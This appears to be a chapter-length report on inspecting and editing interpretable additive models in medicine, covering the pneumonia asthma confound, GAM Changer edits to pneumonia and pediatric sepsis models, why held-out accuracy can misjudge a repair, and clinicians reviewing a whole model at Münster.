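Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 hospital patients with an additive model, using the original training and test sets. The model had one term for each of the 46 features and ten pairwise terms. Its ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The last two methods combine many decision trees and are hard to read, so the researchers lost no accuracy on these patients by choosing a model they could inspect.

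The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, an effect nobody had reported in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed to remove or redraw these two terms if further investigation supported this. In his 2017 slides, Caruana adds a history of heart disease to the list.

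He also advises developers to keep such features in the model. Dropping asthma, a repair the group had considered for the neural network, could have hidden the fault in related features such as wheezing.

The curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs slowly until 66 and then rises steeply. It has a small jump at 67, where the error bars are fairly narrow. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain this jump by changing people's activity, their health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. They are less sure about a second jump, at 86, and propose training on other samples to see whether it persists. The curve also stops rising after about 85. They suggest that treatment may work equally well for older patients, that other illnesses may be more likely to kill them, or that the model may have failed to learn a real increase.

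The odd shape of the heart-rate curve prompted the researchers to check the data, and they found that the records contain no rates between 40 and 120. They called this surprising, but a footnote in the 1997 paper had already explained that the database used zero for both normal values and values missing from the medical record. A table in the same paper gives 124 beats per minute as the upper limit of normal. The curve was still useful because it alerted people who had overlooked or forgotten the footnote.

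The footnote also changes how to read the curve for blood urea nitrogen, where most patients have a value of zero. Caruana and colleagues knew that zero could stand for a normal result, but they took the low risk at zero as a sign that doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. The low risk could equally mean that doctors ordered the test and the result was normal. Caruana and colleagues also note that the low risk below 30 agrees with medical knowledge. But the database counted every result up to 29 as normal, so that part of the curve may be based on few or no recorded values.

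### Labels and overlapping features

A reviewer relies on a curve's label as well as its shape, and two labels changed between the 1997 and 2015 papers. Their lists of 46 features otherwise match. The 1997 list has systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, while the 2015 list has diastolic pressure, the lower number. The 1997 label is probably right, because Lengerich and colleagues also describe a systolic curve from this database. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared the curve with the normal diastolic range of 60 to 80 and found it plausible that values from 20 to 50 greatly increased the risk. Low pressure is dangerous on either measure, so a reviewer could not have detected the mistake from the curve's shape.

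The other change affects one of the newly suspected features, which was called "pleuritic chest pain" in 1997 and "history of chest pain" in 2015. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain that comes from the lining of the lungs and often accompanies pneumonia. The newer label suggests a patient with a heart condition whom doctors watch closely, while the older one suggests a symptom that might bring someone to hospital sooner or be more common in a milder form of the disease. A physician would investigate these possibilities differently.

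The 1997 list also includes a count of how many of ten conditions a patient has, and asthma and chronic lung disease are both among the ten. The count is therefore the exact sum of ten other features. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the ten disease terms and adding 0.10 per disease to the count would change an asthma term of −0.22 to −0.32 without changing any prediction. The size of the asthma term thus depends partly on how the software splits the effect between that term and the count. If a reviewer deletes the asthma term, the model still includes whatever the count adds for having one more disease.

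### The edits of 2022

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, trained an additive model on the same records and edited it with a program that lets users redraw curves on screen. The model had a ROC-AUC of 0.853 before the edits. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. The program measured their effects on a random sample of 5,000 training patients.

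They began with age. The original risk curve fell after 100 to about the level of someone 30 years younger. They replaced this drop with a flat line at the level of slightly younger patients. Without strong evidence that people over 100 are at lower risk, the physicians did not want to risk denying them care.

This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 sampled patients. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, fell by 0.0004, or two patients, both survivors whom the edited model classified as deaths. The program also showed that the 28 patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

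The small loss in accuracy is weak evidence that the edit was safe. Only about 11% of patients in this database died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have an accuracy of about 89%. Accuracy also changes only when an edit switches a patient's prediction between survival and death. The edit may have changed the predicted risk of the other 26 patients without affecting accuracy.

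The second edit smoothed the jump between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. Wang and colleagues feared that patients just below the jump would miss care they needed, so they drew a straight line from the score at 81 to the score at 87. The cause of the jump was still unknown. If it was noise, a straight line is a reasonable correction. If doctors treated the oldest patients less intensively, the jump reflected real deaths that better treatment might have prevented, and smoothing the curve would hide this from the hospital.

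The third edit removed the effect of asthma. Wang and colleagues call this step conservative, because patients with asthma may need an above-average score instead of a neutral one. They did not try to estimate that score and called for further experiments.

All three edits were meant to make the model more cautious about sending vulnerable patients home. But Caruana and colleagues point out that low-risk patients are safer outside hospital. The first edit affected only 28 patients in the sample, so it could hardly cause many unnecessary admissions, but a reviewer who raised every doubtful part of every curve might defeat the purpose of the model.

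### The suspects that remained

Wang and colleagues report no edits to the model's terms for chronic lung disease or chest pain, although the 2015 paper had marked both for investigation. Lengerich and colleagues later published the sizes of all three effects in the same database. The table shows their figures as log-odds, along with the risk each effect would give a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%.

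| Feature | Odds of death | Log-odds | Risk for the example patient | Edit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of chest pain | More than 30% lower | Below −0.36 | Below 7.2% | None reported |
| History of asthma | 20% lower | −0.22 | 8.2% | Effect removed |
| Chronic lung disease | 18% lower | −0.20 | 8.4% | None reported |

Chest pain has the largest effect, lowering the score about as much as being 70 instead of 86 does in the 2015 model. A patient with all three features would have a predicted risk below 5% instead of 10%, and removing the asthma effect would raise it only to about 6%. These calculations use the 2025 estimates, so the exact numbers may differ for the model that Wang's group edited.

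Lengerich and colleagues found at least one more suspicious pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, had a lower risk of death than the curve's trend would suggest. The 2015 paper prints a creatinine curve but does not mention such a fall. It had no space to discuss every term, so the omission does not prove that the fall went unnoticed.

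### How strong the evidence is

The researchers who found the asthma effect again in 2015 and 2022 already knew to look for it, so those findings don't test whether reviewers can discover unknown faults. Caruana co-authored the papers from 1997, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2025. The later work shows that a known fault of this kind is easy to see in an additive model and that a reviewer can remove it in one step. The discovery in the 1990s is better evidence that readable models can expose unknown faults, but it came from rules rather than curves. The rule learner generated 738 candidate rules for the 1997 study, and the published papers do not report how many of them anyone read.

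People noticed the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain by reading the model, but the cause of these patterns is an inference. The 46 features describe patients around the time of admission and do not include treatment, so the researchers could not compare the care that different groups received. Lengerich and colleagues did check treatment records, but for intensive-care patients in another database. Even the explanation for the asthma finding lacks figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care.

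The way patients entered the dataset offers another explanation. Suppose that half of all pneumonia cases are mild, with a 2% risk of death, and half are severe, with a 15% risk. Asthma makes no difference to either risk. Doctors admit everyone with a severe case, but they admit 80% of mild cases among people with asthma and only 20% among others. The death rates among admitted patients would then be

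$$\text{with asthma: } \frac{0.40 \times 2\% + 0.50 \times 15\%}{0.90} = 9.2\%$$

$$\text{without asthma: } \frac{0.10 \times 2\% + 0.50 \times 15\%}{0.60} = 12.8\%$$

Asthma would appear to protect patients even though it had no effect and no one benefited from better treatment. These numbers are invented, and a real model would correct for some of the difference in severity using features such as breathing rate. Deleting the asthma term would be exactly right if selection explained the whole effect, but it would leave the predicted risk too low if intensive treatment explained it. Both could contribute at once, and the curve looks the same in each case.

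No one has counted the faults the reviewers missed. Counting them would require a separate list of faults, such as errors that researchers had planted in the model or problems found by an independent audit of the data. These papers also do not report what happened to patients whose doctors used an edited pneumonia model.

Some faults could not have appeared as a suspicious curve. Pregnancy, the example Caruana's group used to explain their fear of the neural network, is not among the 46 features, so the additive model has no pregnancy term to inspect. Another possible fault comes from when the measurements were taken. According to the 1997 paper, the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whom to admit has only the first readings, which may look better than the values the model learned from. The model could then underestimate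 the risk of patients who are about to get worse, even if every curve made medical sense.

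## Case report: editing a sepsis model, and how an edit is judged

Wang's team edited the pneumonia model with GAM Changer, a free program that runs in a web browser. The team had developed it with physicians so that people who do not write code could repair an additive model themselves, and had described a prototype in *GAM Changer* (2021). The team also used it on a model for children who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team trained that model, made the edits and gave reasons for them, so the case shows how a reviewer decides.

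### The editing tools

GAM Changer draws a risk curve as a row of steps, one for each interval of the feature. The user selects some of the steps and picks a tool. Deleting sets their scores to zero, which is the average for that feature after centring. Aligning sets them all to the leftmost score, the rightmost score or their average. Interpolating draws a straight line from the first step to the last. Another tool uses isotonic regression to make the selected part of the curve only rise or only fall.

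Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never turns back. If $f_k$ is the original score in interval $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of patients there, the new scores $g_k$ minimise

$$\sum_k n_k (g_k - f_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

The table applies the tools to an invented stretch of a temperature curve.

| Temperature (°F) | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
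|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Original score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Forced to rise | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Interpolated | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Aligned to the right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original score drops from 0.50 at 101 to 0.30 at 102, so isotonic regression replaces both values with their weighted average, (20 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.30) / 80 = 0.35. This is higher than the 0.32 at 103, so that interval joins the group and the average becomes 0.34. The next score, 0.60, is higher than 0.34 and doesn't change. The score at 101 changes most because it is based on only 20 patients.

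The method works by averaging, so it lowers a peak whenever it fills a dip. This is appropriate when the dip is noise, but it can do harm when treatment caused the dip. In the invented blood test with a loosely followed guideline, the recorded risks were 12%, 15%, 16%, 15% and 12%, while the untreated risks rose from 12% to 28%. If equal numbers of patients had each result, forcing the curve to rise would give 12% at the lowest result and about 14% at all the others. The new curve looks medically sensible, but it lowers the predicted risk for patients in the middle from 16% to about 14%, when their risk without treatment would be 20%.

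### Safeguards in the program

After every edit, GAM Changer recalculates measures such as accuracy and ROC-AUC on a sample of patients that the user supplies. The user can see the results for the whole sample, for patients in the selected part of the curve, or for one group, such as girls.

Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else in the training data. For each feature, the program calculates the share of patients in each category for both groups, then measures the distance between the two sets of shares. If girls make up half of all patients but 70% of those affected, the distance is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$. The program lists the features with the largest distances first. Chance can also produce a large distance when few patients are affected. The pneumonia edit above age 100 affects only 28 patients, and in a group that small, chance typically shifts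 a 50% share by about nine percentage points.

The program also saves each edit with a time, an identifier and a message. It drafts the message, and users can add their reasons. They can undo any edit or return to an earlier version, and they must examine and confirm all edits before saving the model.

### The edits to the sepsis model

The data came from 26,564 children at a large hospital. Seven features were continuous: age, temperature, oxygen saturation, heart rate, respiratory rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The model used the last four as differences from the normal value for the child's age. Another 83 features recorded whether a keyword such as "pain" or "fever" appeared in the short statement of why the child had come. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.865 on the 20% of the data kept for testing. During a video call with three other researchers, the physician changed three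 of the curves.

| Feature | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | Dip at 103–104°F | Flattened | Possible effect of delayed treatment, which could make these children look healthier than they are |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F | Forced to rise | Conflict with physiology, and a child in a dip might miss care |
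| Respiratory rate | Falling risk at more than 21 breaths below normal | Flattened | No physiological explanation |
| Respiratory rate | Fluctuations at 7–40 breaths above normal | Forced to rise | Faster breathing should only raise the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Falling risk at more than 15 mmHg below normal | Flattened at a score of 0.38 | Safer to treat outliers and errors as high risk |
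| Systolic blood pressure | Fluctuations at 60–80 mmHg above normal | Straight line | No physiological explanation |
| Systolic blood pressure | Sudden rise above 95 mmHg over normal | None | Probably errors, for which a false alarm is safer than a miss |

The physician also decided which parts of the curves to preserve. The temperature curve is nearly flat from 100 to 104°F, which fever-reducing medicine could explain, so only the dip within that range needed to be removed. The curve for fast breathing also has a flat stretch, from 8 to 28 breaths above normal, which a straight line would have erased. Children with bronchiolitis or asthma often breathe at these rates and seldom need treatment for sepsis. Isotonic regression removed the fluctuations and kept most of the flat stretch.

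The edits to blood pressure favored false alarms over misses. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 mmHg below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors, but the physician still wanted the model to flag them. The same curve can need opposite edits for different uses. Wang and colleagues note that they would have edited differently for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms much riskier than misses.

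Some of the edits worked against this preference. Removing the peak near 96°F lowered the scores of children at that temperature. The physician considered the edit at 104–105.5°F conservative because it filled dips, and said that removing unpredictable behaviour was "deeply safer". But isotonic regression must also have lowered the scores just before each dip. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the model's performance after the edits, so it is unknown whether it would raise more alarms overall, or for how many healthy children. Their settings also allowed ten pairwise terms. If any of these involved temperature, editing the temperature curve would not have changed that term.

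### What the sepsis model predicts

Wang and colleagues say the model predicts whether children *should* receive treatment for sepsis, but the outcome in the data was whether they *did*. They also describe the vertical axis of the temperature graph as the log-odds of dying from sepsis, a third outcome. A reviewer could not have told from the graph which outcome the model predicted, since all three could produce a curve with higher risk at both ends.

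The difference matters for children whose sepsis doctors fail to recognise. For example, two groups of 100 children might each include ten with sepsis. In the first group, the symptoms are typical, and doctors treat nine of the ten cases and, as a precaution, 11 children without sepsis. In the second, the symptoms are unusual, and doctors treat four of the ten cases and one child without sepsis. The model would predict a risk of 20% for the first group and 5% for the second, although sepsis is equally common in both. An alarm based on these predictions would be less likely to go off for children in the second group, where doctors already miss more cases.

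Such a model is also hard for a physician to fault because its curves summarise physicians' decisions, so they will tend to match what physicians believe about sepsis, whether or not those beliefs are right. A pattern with no physiological basis may also look like a fault to a physician and yet accurately describe how doctors act. The peak near 96°F could be noise, but it could also come from a guideline to act below a certain temperature. The physician did keep the outcome in mind when explaining the dip at 103–104°F, suggesting that doctors may have waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so treatment began too late to be counted.

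Other developers have chosen different outcomes. Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, set out to predict both clinical interventions and patient outcomes at a British hospital. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* describes models built from the records of five American health systems to predict whether a child will develop sepsis in the next 48 hours. That prediction is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but it brings back confounding by treatment, because a child who gets early treatment may never meet the definition of sepsis.

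van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, recommend that developers state the treatment conditions under which a prediction holds, along with the outcome, the patients and the moment of use. Such a statement would give reviewers the information that the curves lack.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and to monitor it there in a long-term study. As of December 2026, no report of either seems to have appeared. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to GAM Changer's code as October 2023. This is weak evidence about whether the hospital used the model, since it could run an edited model without GAM Changer.

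### Seven data scientists and one curve

To test the program on other users, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the online message board of a software package for additive models. All seven had built such models at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. After an eight-minute tutorial, they edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. They all gave the top rating to the tools for deleting an effect and for forcing a curve to rise or fall.

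These ratings measure satisfaction and come from a few volunteers who already liked additive models. The loan model had no known correct version, so the study could not test whether the edits improved it.

The participants' disagreement is more informative. One curve showed how the chance of repayment depended on the ratio of a person's debts to their income. The score rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, and fell from 8% to 40%. Five participants thought the rise made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. The list of suggested tasks included raising the score for low ratios, which would remove this pattern. Participants were free to ignore the suggestion, and the five did not respond alike:

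- Two of them, identified as P3 and P7, raised the low scores to the level of the flat part. P3 wanted a curve that moved in one direction and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience. P7 did not want to punish people for having no debt.
- P4 was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first.
- P1 kept the rise but smoothed small bumps that looked like overfitting.

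P7's reason is a value judgement, and more data could not refute it. It is also partly legal, because lenders in the participants' field have to explain adverse decisions to applicants. P3 and P7 had both removed odd patterns at work because the explanations would not have made sense. A hospital also has to choose which patterns are acceptable, but a physician who changes a score because of a value judgement should not present the change as a factual correction.

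P3 also worried about arbitrary edits: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues answer that the program records every edit and can reverse it, and P3 thought the record would be useful to auditors. The record shows what someone changed and, if they wrote it down, why, but an auditor still has to decide whether the reason is good. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot stop a user from deliberately adding bias or manipulating predictions, and call for guidelines on editing.

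Another participant, P2, found it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected trends. But choosing among trained models by the shape of their curves also relies on the developer's expectations. This approach may leave less evidence of those expectations, because nobody has to explain why they rejected the other versions.

### Editing and refitting

P5, who works in healthcare, removed features whose curves looked wrong to domain experts. Refitting the model after such a removal can hide the unwanted pattern in correlated features, as with asthma and wheezing.

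The invented pneumonia condition, which contributes −0.32, shows how much can return. Suppose the records also show that 90% of patients with the condition and 2% of the others use an inhaler. The inhaler has no effect of its own, so its contribution is zero while the condition is in the model.

| Repair | Contribution of the condition | Contribution of the inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 | 0 |
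| Edit: delete the term | 0 | 0 |
| Refit without the feature | No longer in the model | −0.26 |

After the refit, most of the condition's apparent benefit shifts to the inhaler term, because about five-sixths of inhaler users have the condition. Nine in ten patients with the condition still receive a misleadingly low score, and the reviewer now has to recognise the fault in the inhaler term instead.

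A similar shift can occur when a developer trains a model with one curve constrained to rise, because the curves of correlated features can take on effects that the constrained curve can't represent. InterpretML's *Releases* records that the software added such constraints in March 2024, but its developers still prefer to adjust the curve after training to make it rise.

Editing has the opposite weakness, because the other curves do not adjust when a reviewer changes one. P3 expected the number of open accounts to capture inexperience, but a manual edit cannot move that effect to the accounts curve, so any part of it that the curve does not already contain is lost. To keep the whole effect in the model, P3 would have needed to refit. Refitting is also right after a correction to the data, as with the missing P/F ratios. When treatment causes the distortion, it is safer to edit the curve and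 leave the feature in the model.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot judge every repair

Developers usually test a change on patients held back from training. This works when the change removes noise, because new patients will not repeat a chance pattern. A smoother curve that predicts their outcomes better is probably an improvement, if enough of them fall in the relevant range. The team did not test the medical edits this way within GAM Changer. In both cases it loaded 5,000 patients from the training data. The model had already fitted some of the noise in their records, which biased the comparison towards the original curves.

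When treatment distorts the training data, as with asthma, it distorts the held-out data too. The table shows how this affects the comparison of three versions of the model for the invented pneumonia condition.

| Model | Predicted risk for patients with the condition | Gap from the recorded 7.4% | Gap from the untreated 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 0 points | 12.6 points |
| Term deleted | 9.6% | 2.2 points | 10.4 points |
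| Term and baseline corrected | 20% | 12.6 points | 0 points |

Held-out accuracy ranks these models in the reverse order of their usefulness for deciding whom to admit. A test on all patients might barely show the difference, because few have the condition. Testing only patients with the condition makes the apparent loss of accuracy larger, which could lead a reviewer to reject a correct repair. Wang and colleagues call accuracy on training and test data "a secondary metric" and intend their accuracy display mainly to warn against accidents.

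Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, derived the size of this error for ROC-AUC. They considered a randomized trial in which an analyst measures a model separately on treated and untreated patients and averages the results in proportion to the size of the groups. The expected result is

$$\hat\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha + \beta\sigma$$

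where $\theta$ is the model's true ROC-AUC for outcomes without treatment. The quantity $\sigma$ is the covariance between a patient's rank in the model's predictions and the change in risk that treatment causes. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the share of patients treated and on the death rates, and $\beta$ is always positive.

When treatment saves lives, the change in risk is negative, so a model that ranks the patients who benefit most near the top has a lower $\sigma$ and a lower measured ROC-AUC. If intensive care explains the low death rate among patients with asthma, correcting the asthma term would have this effect, because it moves patients who benefit from care up the ranking. Suppose half the patients in a trial receive treatment and 10% of those treated die. Then $\beta$ is 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 5.6, and lowering $\sigma$ by 0.005 lowers the measured ROC-AUC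 by 0.028, which is twice the gap between the additive model and logistic regression on the pneumonia data.

### Evidence that could judge a correction

To check a corrected risk, researchers need to know what happens to similar patients who do not receive the treatment. Hospital records contain some untreated patients, but doctors usually had a reason not to treat them. Analysts can compensate by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens point out that this fails when a hospital follows a strict rule, such as offering extra support to everyone whose risk index is above 10, because the rule leaves no comparable untreated patients.

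Adding treatment to the model as another feature is not enough either. Van Geloven and colleagues tested this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. The model predicts a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure. Changing the medicine entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. The medicine is unlikely to be harming her, since people who take it have often had high blood pressure for years and the model has no feature for that history. Training only on people who do not take the medicine would again give about 11%, because they are healthier to begin with.

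If treatment records also show why doctors treated each patient and when treatment started and stopped, researchers can use them to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues call this prediction under interventions. They warn that it depends on having measured every important reason for treatment, an assumption that researchers have to justify with medical knowledge.

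*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies the idea to the records of four million people in the United Kingdom. When a patient returns after starting medicine for high blood pressure, a model may lower the predicted risk twice, once for the medicine and again for the lower reading it produced. An existing method gave inconsistent risks over time for this reason. The new method uses the blood pressure the patient would have had without the medicine, which removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking patients. The estimates can still be wrong if the records omit a reason for treatment.

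Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides who receives treatment. A reviewer could compare an edited curve with the risk measured directly in the untreated group. But van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that withheld antibiotics at random from children who probably have sepsis.

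A trial can instead test the effect of using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without it and comparing their patients' outcomes. Monitoring the model's accuracy after deployment is a poor substitute. If a model correctly warns that 20% of a group will die untreated, and doctors respond with care that cuts deaths to 6%, the prediction no longer matches the outcomes even though it helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this for hospitals that had previously treated everyone or no one. If a model's predicted risks match the observed risks both before and after deployment, then either it changed no treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. They also observe that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance.

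Even a good trial of this kind provides little evidence about a single edit. A trial with 10,000 pneumonia patients would include only about 56 affected by the edit above age 100. Measuring that edit's effect separately would also require giving some clinicians the unedited model, which the reviewers believe is dangerous. A trial is better suited to testing the whole edited model, while the case for a particular edit will usually depend on treatment records and earlier trials of the treatment itself.

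Where a randomized trial is impractical, researchers can compare patients who score just above the alert threshold with patients who score just below it. The two groups should be similar except for the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change over time, by also calculating the score each patient would have had under earlier versions. A hospital could use the extended method for a model that reviewers edit after deployment. The comparison covers only patients near the threshold, so it would not test an edit that mainly affects patients far from it.

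## Field studies: clinicians reviewing a whole model

The reviewers of the pneumonia and sepsis models changed only a few curves. A hospital that wants to rely on an additive model needs people to review all of its terms. Hegselmann and colleagues reported in 2022 on a team that did this at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. Other researchers have asked clinicians to judge risks before seeing what a model had learned, which may avoid some of the difficulties the Münster team had.

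### Four hours in Münster

The Münster model predicts which intensive care patients will return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days of discharge to an ordinary ward. Of 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, 891 (5.7%) had this outcome.

An EBM can't take in a series of measurements over time. The developers therefore summarised each series by its median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over several periods before discharge, and ended up with 1,423 candidate features. They capped the model at 80 single-feature curves and 20 pairwise terms so that people could read it all in a reasonable time. Automatic selection produced a model with 80 curves and five pairwise terms.

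Three people reviewed the model together: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. For each term, they agreed on what it showed, checked whether any of the four problems they had listed beforehand applied, and then decided whether to remove it. Reviewing the 85 terms took four hours, or about three minutes each.

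The team kept 52 terms without objection, kept 15 despite a problem and removed 18. A term could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Terms with this problem | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interpretable | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Disparity in care | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the curves had something wrong with them, so the team removed a term only if the problem was clear and affected a range of values with many patients. As a result, seven terms that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model.

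The lack of reported disparities is weak evidence that the model had none. Sex was a candidate feature, but the selection procedure left it out. Apart from age, the 85 terms described measurements, treatments and time in hospital, so no curve would have directly shown worse care for women or poorer patients. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that automatic selection may have dropped important confounders before anyone could see them.

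### The clotting-time curves

The review's clearest success was with partial thromboplastin time, the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot in a laboratory test. The model had five curves for it, covering the highest and lowest values over different periods. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds.

While looking at the histograms, the team realised that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting time. The low risk was an artefact of the earlier procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five curves.

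This is better evidence of discovery than the later work on asthma and pneumonia, where the researchers already knew what to look for. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, the problem first came up during the review, although a senior physician had already helped prepare the data. The discovery also took local knowledge, because a physician from another hospital could have seen the odd dip in the curve but would not have known about the change in procedure.

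### The pairwise terms

The team removed all five pairwise terms because nobody could interpret them. One combined age with how much base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance, varied over three days. The reviewers could see that patients over 71 had a high predicted risk when the variation was large, but could not work out what this meant for a patient's care because doctors do not normally consider the two together.

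These five terms had the highest importance scores in the model, where importance is how far a term moves the average patient's log-odds. They made up about 14% of the total importance, and all 18 removed terms together made up about 29%. The review therefore changed the model's predictions more than one would expect from the number of terms removed.

The published record of the decisions is partly inconsistent. One curve for haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, raises the predicted risk between about 25% and 28.5% and lowers it on both sides. This contradicts the medical expectation that risk rises as haematocrit falls. A figure in the paper shows the curve as excluded, but the list of terms shows it as kept, and the total of 67 remaining curves matches the list. A hospital adopting a reviewed model should check the saved model against the reviewers' notes.

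### Accuracy before and after the review

Hegselmann and colleagues relied mainly on PR-AUC because few patients had the outcome. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, with recall, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A model that guessed at random would have a PR-AUC of about 0.06 here, the share of patients with the outcome. The table gives results on the held-out data, with standard deviations across five splits by time.

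| Model | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and 5 pairwise terms | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves, after the review | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on the held-out data, which is true in comparison with the 85-term model that the team inspected. An EBM learns its single-feature curves before adding pairwise terms, so deleting all the pairs should roughly restore the 80-curve model. Compared with that model, the one left after the inspection has a lower PR-AUC and almost the same ROC-AUC. The gain therefore seems to come from dropping the pairwise terms, which a developer could have done without physicians. The differences in PR-AUC are also smaller than the standard deviations, so the study does not show whether also removing 13 curves made the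 model better or worse.

Unlike a correction for asthma, the clotting-time repair could have improved accuracy on held-out data, because the developers tested on the most recent patients, many of whom probably had measurements from the new procedure. But the paper does not report the effect of removing only the five clotting curves, and removing the other eight may have offset any benefit.

The reviewed model performed about as well as a gradient boosting machine (PR-AUC 0.123) that used all 1,423 features and was too complex to read. Neither was very accurate. To catch half of the patients with the outcome, the reviewed model had to flag about nine patients for each one it caught.

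The team also tested its approach on MIMIC-IV, the American intensive-care records, after training new curves on those patients. The PR-AUC was 0.221 and the ROC-AUC 0.760. This suggests that the chosen features are useful in another hospital, but the team did not test the curves that the physicians had approved, and the paper mentions no review of the new ones.

### Where the reviewers struggled

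Hegselmann and colleagues call the review's results mixed. The physicians easily grasped the idea of the model. Their main difficulty was deciding when a fault was bad enough to justify removing a curve. Many of these decisions were close, and the researchers expect that another team would often have decided differently, but they could not measure this because only one team reviewed the model.

The format of the curves also didn't match how doctors think. Physicians normally consider many measurements together and follow them over a patient's whole stay, but each risk curve covers a single number from a fixed period before discharge. Trends and measures of spread were especially hard to judge. A doctor may know what low blood calcium means but have no expectation about its slope over three days.

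Two of the team's habits could make a review unreliable. The reviewers tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also relied more on the model when a curve was harder to interpret, assuming the algorithm had found a useful relationship, so they found it harder to justify removing the curves they were least able to understand and check.

The researchers suggest letting clinicians choose understandable features before training, and defining the model's use more clearly so that reviewers can apply more specific rules. These changes might make it easier to decide what to remove, but they would not stop reviewers from inventing a plausible explanation for a curve after seeing it.

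### Judging the risk before seeing the data

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues first asked clinicians how dangerous a combination of findings was, without showing them the death rate in the data. They then compared the clinicians' assessments with that rate.

Their model adds up the contributions of rules instead of curves. The RuleFit algorithm trains many small decision trees, turns each path through a tree into a rule, and keeps the rules that contribute most to the prediction. A rule might apply to patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. The algorithm used 17 features of 24,508 patients in MIMIC-II to produce 126 rules that predicted death in hospital.

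Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco used a website to judge all 126 rules. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges in the group it described, next to those of all patients. They rated the group's risk on a five-point scale from much lower to much higher than average. Each clinician took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. The researchers then ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the share of patients in each group who had died. They marked a rule for investigation if its two ranks were far apart.

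Groups that the clinicians considered higher-risk generally had higher death rates. The researchers proposed three kinds of explanation for the 12 rules with the largest gaps.

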